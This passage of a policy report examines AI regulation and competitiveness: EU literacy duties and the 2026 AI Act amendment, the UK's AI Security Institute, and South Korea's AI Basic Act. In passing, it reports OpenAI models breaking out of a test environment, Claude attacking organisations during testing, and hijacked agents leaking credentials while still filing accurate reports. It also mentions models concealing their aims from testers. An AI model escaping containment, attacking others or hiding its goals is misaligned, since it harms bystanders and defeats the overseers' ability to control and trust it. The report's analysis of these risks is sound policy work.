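There is little evidence of how large the burden was. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, but that figure covers the whole package, including changes to registration and technical documentation. It did not prepare an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. The Commission's draft recital had also called the literacy duty "ineffective", but legislators left that word out of the final version, perhaps because nobody had enforced the duty yet and it had had little chance to work.

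This history is hard to reconcile with the claim about competitiveness and users, because a programme to cut burdens weakened a duty to train users. The EU still promotes literacy, and public bodies now have more to do under Article 4 than before, but the EU has stopped asking companies to reach a standard. To fit these facts, the claim would have to be that competitiveness favours training that is optional for companies and works against duties on them, including a duty to train.

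The American programmes fit this revised version, since Trump's order, the Labor Department's framework and the LIFT AI Act all promote literacy without requiring employers to train anyone. Two governments are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the United States never had a general literacy duty to weaken.

### Whether training makes people safer

A law that makes users responsible for safety works only if training helps them notice mistakes. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by randomly assigning 758 management consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to use it. About half of the consultants worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing wrong answer. To avoid that answer, they had to compare a spreadsheet with interview notes.

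About 84 percent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70 percent of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60 percent of those who used it with training. The training covered how to use GPT-4 effectively, and it may have made the consultants trust the model more. On separate tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results.

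Current models are far better than GPT-4 and might solve that business case. But they still make mistakes, and if mistakes become rarer, users will have less practice at finding them. The experiment also suggests that the content of a course matters a good deal, since lessons in prompting, like those in the Labor Department's productivity areas, may not help people catch errors and could even make them less careful.

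Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied people with more relevant training. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. A randomly chosen half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases.

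The doctors who received the faulty advice scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped, and untrained doctors might have scored even lower. But it does show that professionals who knew the subject and had been taught to look for errors still missed some. Few employers are likely to give their staff 20 hours of training, and the EU's new wording does not require them to.

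The Commission's research centre has tested human oversight on a larger scale. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

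The participants' decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In this experiment, changing the system helped more than having a person supervise it. The study did not test training, and a course on discrimination might have changed the result. But the participants worked in personnel or banking, so they were the kind of people a bank would put in charge of such a system.

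### Errors that users cannot see

Better training could probably improve these results, especially if it gave people practice with realistic mistakes. It would not help with risks that users can't detect from what they see. A loan officer sees one applicant at a time, and each refusal may look reasonable. If the system refuses women slightly more often than men with the same finances, the difference appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. The bank, the developer or a regulator with access to the data could make that comparison.

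A hijacked AI agent, like those in the American testing center's simulations, could send out a password and still deliver an accurate report, so an employee who checked the report would find nothing wrong. The employee would be even less likely to catch a model that conceals its aims, which specialists' tests can also miss.

Users also can't prevent thieves from stealing a model or other people from misusing it. A literacy course for nurses doesn't stop a stranger from asking the same model for help with a biological weapon, and a course in writing better prompts would make that stranger more dangerous.

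## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The literacy duty is a small part of the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act places duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, to address problems that a well-trained user could not fix. In July 2026, as part of a drive for competitiveness, the EU amended the Act to postpone many of these duties before they began to apply. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and allowed Commission officials to inspect AI companies' offices.

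### Uptake and protection in Article 1

The Act's official purpose, as given on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, is to make the EU's single market work better, encourage people to adopt "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and support innovation. It must also ensure "a high level of protection" for people's health, safety and basic rights.

The market comes first in the Act because the EU has no general power to legislate on AI safety. It relied instead on its power to harmonise national rules that would otherwise obstruct trade between member countries. Even the Act's strictest duties are therefore meant partly to let a company sell the same product in all 27 countries, and in that sense the Act was a competitiveness law from the start.

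The Act's purpose clause does not give its two aims quite equal weight. Legislators undertook to "ensure" protection but only to "promote" the uptake of trustworthy AI and "support" innovation. A consumer group could argue that the aim of promoting uptake therefore does not cover untrustworthy AI, and a company could reply that nobody will adopt a trustworthy system that costs too much to certify. The 2026 amendment left the clause unchanged, so the changes to the duties cannot have come from a new statement of purpose.

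The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and border control. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, if the product needs an outside check before sale. Developers of both must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

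### From the Draghi report to the November proposal

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on European competitiveness at the request of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), he warned that "excessive regulatory and administrative burden" can hold companies back. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes his recommendation to remove overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law.

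Draghi also objected to the EU's precautionary approach to technology. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* quotes his example, the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A year later, proposals at a conference on his report's progress included a pause on the high-risk rules (Markeviciute, 2025).

By then the Commission was rewriting EU law on many subjects. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, covering areas from farming to chemicals. The one on AI followed in November. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that consultations revealed missing technical standards and delays in appointing national authorities. It proposes starting the high-risk rules only once standards or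 other support are available.

The Commission assured legislators that its amendments would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates or the main requirements for them. That was a fair description of the scope of its own draft. The Council and the Parliament later changed the scope, as the negotiating history in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shows.

| Subject | Original Act | Commission, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
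|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready | From December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as lifts | From August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation | From August 2028 |
| "Safety component" | "Safety function" left undefined | No change | Narrower definition |
| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | No change | Under the machinery rules |
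| Registration of systems on the high-risk list that their makers judge to be low-risk | Required | Dropped | Kept, with less information |
| AI for non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Banned from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From August 2025 | No change | No change |

### Delays that can become permanent

The new dates give companies 16 more months to comply for high-risk uses and a year more for products. Some systems will be exempt for much longer, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start unless its design later changes significantly. The EU clarified in the amendment that a single unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

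Suppose that in October 2027 a company launches a program that screens job applications. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. Under the amendment, the company can sell the same design to new employers in 2029 without meeting them. Discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant would have to prove discrimination even though the company never had to document the program's training data.

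Most software changes often, so many products will probably lose this exemption. But the exemption gives companies a reason not to redesign flawed products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### Which parts of a lift are high-risk

The original Act defined a safety component as one that fulfilled a "safety function" or whose failure would endanger people or property. Legislators have now specified that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would be dangerous.

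The Commission uses lifts as one example to explain the rules. A manufacturer might add AI that predicts where people will be waiting and sends lifts there. Under the old definition, an official could have argued that this served a safety function by preventing crowding on the landings. The new definition takes the system out of the high-risk category because its purpose is efficiency and people wait longer if it fails. AI that decides whether the doors can close safely is still high-risk. For the dispatch system, the manufacturer no longer has to carry out the testing and prepare the documentation required in that category.

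A system that detects unusual vibrations in a lift and books repairs is harder to classify. The manufacturer could describe its purpose as avoiding breakdowns. If engineers still inspect the lift on the usual schedule, a missed warning may only lead to an inconvenient repair. But if the owner has cut inspections because the AI seems reliable, a missed warning could lead to an injury, and the AI could count as a safety component however the manufacturer describes it.

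The narrower definition probably removes fewer systems than it appears to, because systems whose failure would be dangerous still count. The lift-dispatching system was only arguably high-risk under the old wording. A less prominent clause may matter more. If a product needs an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, AI in that product no longer counts as high-risk by the product route, even if its purpose is to keep people safe.

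### Machinery and mid-sized companies

Germany pushed hard to limit the Act's effect on industry. In April 2026 its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told company executives he wanted to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket" where possible, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The Parliament wanted to move all the regulated products, not only machinery, to their own sector rules. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release lists medical devices, radio equipment and toys as examples.

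The final text exempts only AI in machinery, such as an industrial press, from the direct application of the AI Act's requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, including rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by August 2028. If the Commission finishes on time, developers of AI for machinery should face similar requirements on the same date as other product makers, but the Commission has already missed one statutory deadline under the Act.

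The list of requirements to be copied across omits the AI Act's duties on deployers, so a factory that runs the press will have no duty under the Act to train the person who oversees its AI. Workplace safety law may require similar training, but a competitiveness measure has again removed a training duty.

Legislators also extended some of the relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Small mid-caps must still meet the high-risk requirements, but they may use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. For most breaches, their maximum fine is now the lower of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, rather than the higher. A company with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million.

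### New bans and inspectors

The two new bans were not in the Commission's proposal. The Council and the Parliament both asked for them in March 2026, after a scandal in January over Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Eunews reports that Arba Kokalari, a member of the Parliament who co-led its work on the amendment, said "we all know what Grok and X did".

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems designed to make child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not offer a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators suggested safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. An organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only if it sets out to make such material.

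Legislators added this new developer duty to a law intended to reduce burdens. They could have relied on warning users or prosecuting those who misuse the tools. They put most of the work on developers because the people in the images have no control over the software and may not know it exists.

The amendment also strengthens the AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter offices, copy and seal records, and demand access to systems. They can also fine companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until a company complies. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and name the companies. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas,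 including AI in regulated products and some systems used by police and financial institutions.

The Commission presented central supervision as a simplification, and many companies would rather deal with one regulator than 27. This change can both make business easier and strengthen enforcement if the office has enough staff. The Commission estimated that the new work would need 53 full-time staff, including 15 it could reassign from other jobs.

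### The rules for general-purpose models

Duties on companies that build general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

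Draghi had singled out these extra requirements, yet the 2026 amendment changed neither the threshold nor the duties. This suggests that complaints about competitiveness are not enough to remove developer duties. But these duties already applied, so late preparation gave legislators no reason to postpone them. They also fall mainly on a few large developers, many of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect manufacturers and employers across Europe.

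A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit, and hold the model back or add safeguards if the risk is too high. The code covers a wider range of risks than Trump's Executive Order 14409, which focuses on hacking.

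Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have to meet the Act's duties either way. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *Former ECB chief demands GDPR cuts and AI Act pause*. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. Only formal standards can do that, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

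For the first year, the Commission could not fine companies that broke these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate them and fine them up to 3 percent of annual sales. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In an early test of these powers, the Commission asked both companies for information in October.

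Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies here. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

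If the Act's research exemption covers pre-release tests, the Act will have a large gap in its coverage of loss of control. Developers often learn what a model can do by testing it before release, and a model that escapes during testing can harm people who never agreed to take part. In November 2025 the Commission promised to prioritize guidance on the research exemptions, but the examples it gave were medicines and medical devices.

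### Was protection cut?

The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in May 2026 that the deal "rolls back key consumer protections". Its director general, Agustin Reyna, objected to the removal of AI systems from the rules and to the Commission's new power to limit some requirements for regulated products later. The second objection is partly speculative, because the Commission may use that power only where sector law offers equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to say which requirements it will limit.

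BEUC's case is stronger on timing. Rules that start in December 2027 will not help a person rejected by an untested hiring system early that year, and the exemption for existing products extends the problem. But the negotiations restored some of what the Commission had wanted to cut. Legislators kept the registration requirement for systems that companies judge to be low-risk, which BEUC welcomed, and refused to move medical devices and toys out of the Act.

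Others complained that very little had changed. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's high-risk demands excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA called the delay the "bare minimum". They have a point about the requirements, since a company launching a hiring system in 2028 will face much the same ones as it would have in 2026. But the new bans and inspection powers are more than cosmetic, and the delay matters a good deal to people who need the protection now.

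### Were the late standards to blame?

The Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that officials denied the delay was a retreat. The Act's high-risk requirements are broad, and a company that follows the standards can presume it complies with the requirements they cover.

The record supports much of this explanation. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the EU had kept to the original date, careful companies would have spent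 money guessing at the requirements, and some less careful ones would have had no authority checking on them.

Even so, the delay wasn't inevitable. The requirements were already law, and companies could have followed them without standards, though at greater cost. The Commission could also have issued its own specifications or guidance, but that work was late too. Legislators might have started with the requirements that need the least technical detail, such as keeping records and telling deployers about a system's known limits.

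Legislators also rejected the Commission's plan to start applying the rules once standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. They made those dates fixed instead. This gave companies certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start for the people the rules are meant to protect.

Late standards explain even less about the rest of the amendment. They do not justify lower maximum fines for mid-sized companies, and they affect medical devices as much as machinery, yet the amendment removed only machinery from the Act. German pressure on behalf of industry better explains that choice. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes the amendment as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". The missed deadlines gave the EU a good reason to reopen the Act, and governments and industry used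 the opportunity to ask for changes that had little to do with standards.

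## The United Kingdom's growth agenda and its AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators. Its aims, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), were to drive growth, build public trust and "strengthen the UK's position as a global leader in AI". The government has since put more money into testing frontier models, but it has not passed the law it promised for the companies that build them.

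### Five principles and a duty to consider growth

The white paper gave regulators five principles, which Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* lists as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. For a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, fairness might mean checking the scores for discrimination, and contestability might mean letting a rejected applicant challenge the result. DSIT proposed no new legislation or regulator. Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) quotes DSIT's warning that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation".

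This arrangement works best where a regulator already knows the industry. For example, the medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool. But no regulator is responsible for checking a frontier model before anyone uses it. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that sees merit in the approach, warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and expertise to deal with AI.

Many of these regulators must also consider economic growth under the Deregulation Act 2015. According to the Department for Business and Trade, this growth duty took effect in March 2017, and in May 2024 the government extended it to the regulators of communications, energy and water. The communications regulator, Ofcom, also enforces online safety law, so it must now consider growth when it deals with harmful AI content. Because the duty is six years older than the white paper and applies to everything these regulators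 do, its effect on AI is hard to isolate.

### The financial regulator's secondary objective

In 2023, Parliament gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and financial markets, a different kind of competitiveness clause. The FCA describes its main aim as making markets function well. Its three operational objectives under that aim are an "appropriate degree of protection for consumers", the integrity of the financial system, and effective competition. The 2023 clause added a secondary objective, which is to help the British economy grow and compete with other countries over the longer term while keeping to international standards.

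"Secondary" means that the FCA may pursue growth only in ways that also serve its main objectives. Suppose a bank wants to launch a chatbot to advise people in debt. The FCA could let the bank test the chatbot itself or insist on an outside auditor. If both options protect borrowers equally well, the secondary objective favours the cheaper one. If the auditor would catch more bad advice and borrowers need that protection, the FCA cannot drop the auditor to attract business to London.

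The ranking is less strict than it looks, because the FCA decides how much protection is "appropriate". It could conclude that the bank's own test is good enough, and would then decide on the basis of growth. The secondary objective is also stronger than the general growth duty in one respect, because the FCA has to advance growth where it reasonably can, whereas a regulator meets the general duty by considering it.

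In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan to write new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the duty on firms to seek good outcomes for their customers. Instead, it offered firms help with testing. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, explained the offer by saying the regulator had committed to being "increasingly tech positive to support growth" (Financial Reporter, *FCA to launch live AI testing service*).

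In the FCA's AI Live Testing service, a firm checks a nearly finished AI tool in real conditions with the FCA's support, and the FCA learns how such tools might affect consumers and markets. Participation is voluntary, and firms compete for places, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) explains. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, and it planned two groups of about five to ten each, according to RegAlert's summary (2025). The first group was due to start in October 2025, and the FCA's *FS25/5* gives 24 March 2026 as the closing date for applications to the second. The FCA will not publish its evaluation until early 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether live testing catches faults that firms would have missed.

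Live testing builds safety into deployers' procedures instead of relying on teaching customers to spot a chatbot's mistakes. But banks often buy their models from technology companies, and respondents to the FCA's consultation named these suppliers' lack of transparency as one of the difficulties. The FCA can ask a bank what it tested, but it has much less power to find out how the developer trained the model.

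Rusu's remark links the service directly to growth, but the FCA might have offered something similar without its secondary objective. In 2016, seven years before it had that objective, it opened a "sandbox" where firms could try out new products under supervision. The objective has probably influenced the FCA's priorities more than its decision to offer the service. Parliament ranked the objective second, but the FCA's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2024/25* has a chapter called "Putting growth and competitiveness at the heart of the FCA approach".

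### From "safety" to "security"

The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, was also linked to growth from the start. In the institute's founding document, DSIT wrote that advanced AI could "drive economic growth and productivity" before describing the institute's work.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change of name to the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also presented the change as a way of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Fortune (2025). American politics may also have played a part. Days before the announcement, the US vice-president,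 JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety.

The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts this with the original remit, which included social harms. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

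The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias. Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The joint British and American tests of OpenAI's o1, two months before the renaming, support Hogarth's account, since they covered hacking, biology and AI development but not bias. The government seems to have cut a subject that was more prominent in the institute's remit than in its tests of models. Even so, it ruled out future work on bias by the public body best equipped to do it.

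The institute's narrower remit still covers the risk that people lose control of AI. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. By contrast, the American center's list of tasks after its own renaming did not mention loss of control.

### What the institute did next

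The institute's May 2025 research agenda covered cyberattacks, weapons and crime, as well as AI systems that act autonomously and AI's power to influence people. Two months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for outside research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment research deals with models that misbehave without anyone misusing them, so a government that wanted only to stop criminals from misusing AI would have had little reason to fund it.

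The institute also continued testing models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in a written answer that it had tested more than 30 by October 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and notes that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its testing tools. More recently, the institute found that two OpenAI systems could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours.

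In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the use of AI to build better AI. It said that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham had the letter published on the day he discussed it with MPs.

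The government started the taskforce that became the institute with £100 million in 2023. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, without specifying how many years it covers. The same package provides £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million for two programmes that use AI to find and fix weaknesses in the country's cyber defences. The institute therefore receives about 29 percent of the £415 million listed under AI security. Most of the rest pays for protection against attacks, regardless of which AI model the attackers use.

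### Why growth and testing went together

The AI Security Institute grew under three prime ministers from two parties, all of whom wanted AI to make the country richer. Burnham credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding it. If growth language pushed governments to replace technical safety work with user training, the institute should have shrunk.

The institute has been able to do so much partly because its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, so it can study hacking without giving up biology or alignment. Staffing also helped. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has brought leading technical specialists into government although it pays less than private companies. Neither factor explains why governments that wanted growth kept funding it.

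One reason is that ministers came to describe safety as a condition for growth. The Treasury argued that the economic opportunities of AI "will only be realised" if the country can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Narayan told a UK Parliament committee that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and objected to treating innovation and safety as a trade-off. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain could also earn money by exporting its skill in testing AI.

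The institute's position probably matters more. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to do anything, so its tests place little burden on industry. Most of the models it tests come from American and Chinese companies, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a British one. The American center, by contrast, reports to an administration that has publicly declared American AI dominant. A growing institute with no powers let ministers show that they took safety seriously without choosing between safety and growth.

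This lack of power has limited the institute's access to models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 MPs found some developers had not given the institute access before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's summit. The business committee points out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

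### The AI bill

In its reply to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the Labour government elected in July 2024 agreed that Britain needed AI legislation and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute, citing media reports, wrote that the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties and make the AI Security Institute more independent of ministers.

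The tone had changed by July 2025, when the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. She began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and answered that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Clark, 2025). That principle suits a loan-scoring system but works poorly for frontier models, which can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment in 2026.

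Pressure for an AI law grew during 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), examined gaps in existing protections, including those against discrimination, and called for comprehensive legislation. In its reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. In November, the business committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports or stop a release.

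Ministers have given different answers on AI legislation. In October, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 30 November, Burnham said that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has set no timetable for a bill. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, covering human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good.

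On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a new law. He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the worry was that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

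This is strong evidence that competitiveness concerns can block a legal duty on developers, because the business minister gave them as the reason. It also shows a drawback of voluntary testing. The institute depends on developers' goodwill, so its success has become an argument against a law requiring access.

The fear may be exaggerated. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU has imposed duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the leading American developers still sell there. Britain is a smaller market, though, so a developer might be more willing to leave it. A company could also keep selling in Britain but stop giving the institute early access, unless the law required that access.

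In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new government clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that description is right, ministers could impose some duties on AI developers without an AI bill, although Reynolds's remarks suggest they would hesitate to use the power.

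The bill's main duties fall on organisations that attackers might target. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the bill would tighten security rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centres, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to file a report if an AI agent broke into its records. The business committee found no equivalent duty on the company that built the agent, even if the company had seen it do the same thing in testing.

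## The AI laws of South Korea and Japan

Unlike Britain, South Korea and Japan each have a general AI law that covers both promoting AI and building trust in it. South Korea's legislators gave companies specific duties, which the science ministry then interpreted narrowly. Japan's legislators gave companies hardly any duties that the government can enforce.

### Why Korea combined promotion with regulation

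The purpose of South Korea's framework act, often called the AI Basic Act, is "to protect human rights and dignity" and improve the quality of life, "while strengthening national competitiveness by establishing essential regulations" for trust and the sound development of AI. In CSET's translation, regulation is a way to become more competitive. An official could cite that wording to defend a rule that makes buyers trust Korean AI, and a company could reply that the rule is not "essential".

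Much of the act concerns promoting AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI and its industry, and ten on ethics and trust.

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the combination of promotion and regulation as partly a political bargain. It reports that officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT implied informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and had to include regulation to win over civil society groups and progressive legislators. Park is not a neutral observer. He is a law professor who sits on the presidential council on AI strategy, and in 2021 he advised the ministry against copying the EU's approach.

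The ministry had also wanted the act to state a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. In 2023, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting that principle, and legislators left it out of the version they passed in December 2024. The bill lost its strongest competitiveness clause before it became law, but the ministry still had to write the decree and guidelines.

### Labels, high-impact uses and very large models

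A company that provides generative AI must tell users so in advance and label the output. Under the ministry's guidelines, a logo on the screen is enough while the user stays inside the app. A downloaded image must carry either a visible label or a machine-readable mark along with at least one notice that people can see or hear. Realistic fakes need a label that people can recognise without software.

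These rules respond to worries about false news. Town, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of South Koreans said YouTube was their main news source. But the act does not apply to the private individuals who, according to Park, make most deepfakes, and anyone can crop out a visible label.

The rules for high-impact AI cover areas such as medical devices, drinking water, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company must check whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must manage the system's risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee it and keep records. The category resembles the EU's high-risk AI, though the Korean act bans no uses outright.

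Companies should also "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effects on people's basic rights. They face no penalty for skipping the assessment, but public bodies must give priority to products that have had one. This could be a strong incentive for a company that sells to state-run hospitals or schools, but a weak incentive for one that sells to private employers.

The third set of duties concerns safety. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The ministry's draft rules also set time limits for reporting, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

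Legislators left the compute threshold for these models to the decree, which sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. This is the figure in Biden's revoked executive order and ten times the EU's threshold. The model must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad, significant harm to life, physical safety or basic rights.

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model anywhere met the threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily. Park cites an estimate that puts Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at five times the threshold, but says that no Korean model reaches it. The safety duties therefore fall only on foreign developers for now. This may help explain why the ministry left them largely intact while narrowing the rules for high-impact AI, which affect companies across the Korean economy.

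### How the ministry narrowed the high-impact rules

Suppose a developer makes hiring software, a start-up resells it, and an employer uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the employer would both have duties meant to protect the applicant. The Korean act puts duties on "AI business operators", including those who use AI to provide products or services, and many people expected that term to cover the employer.

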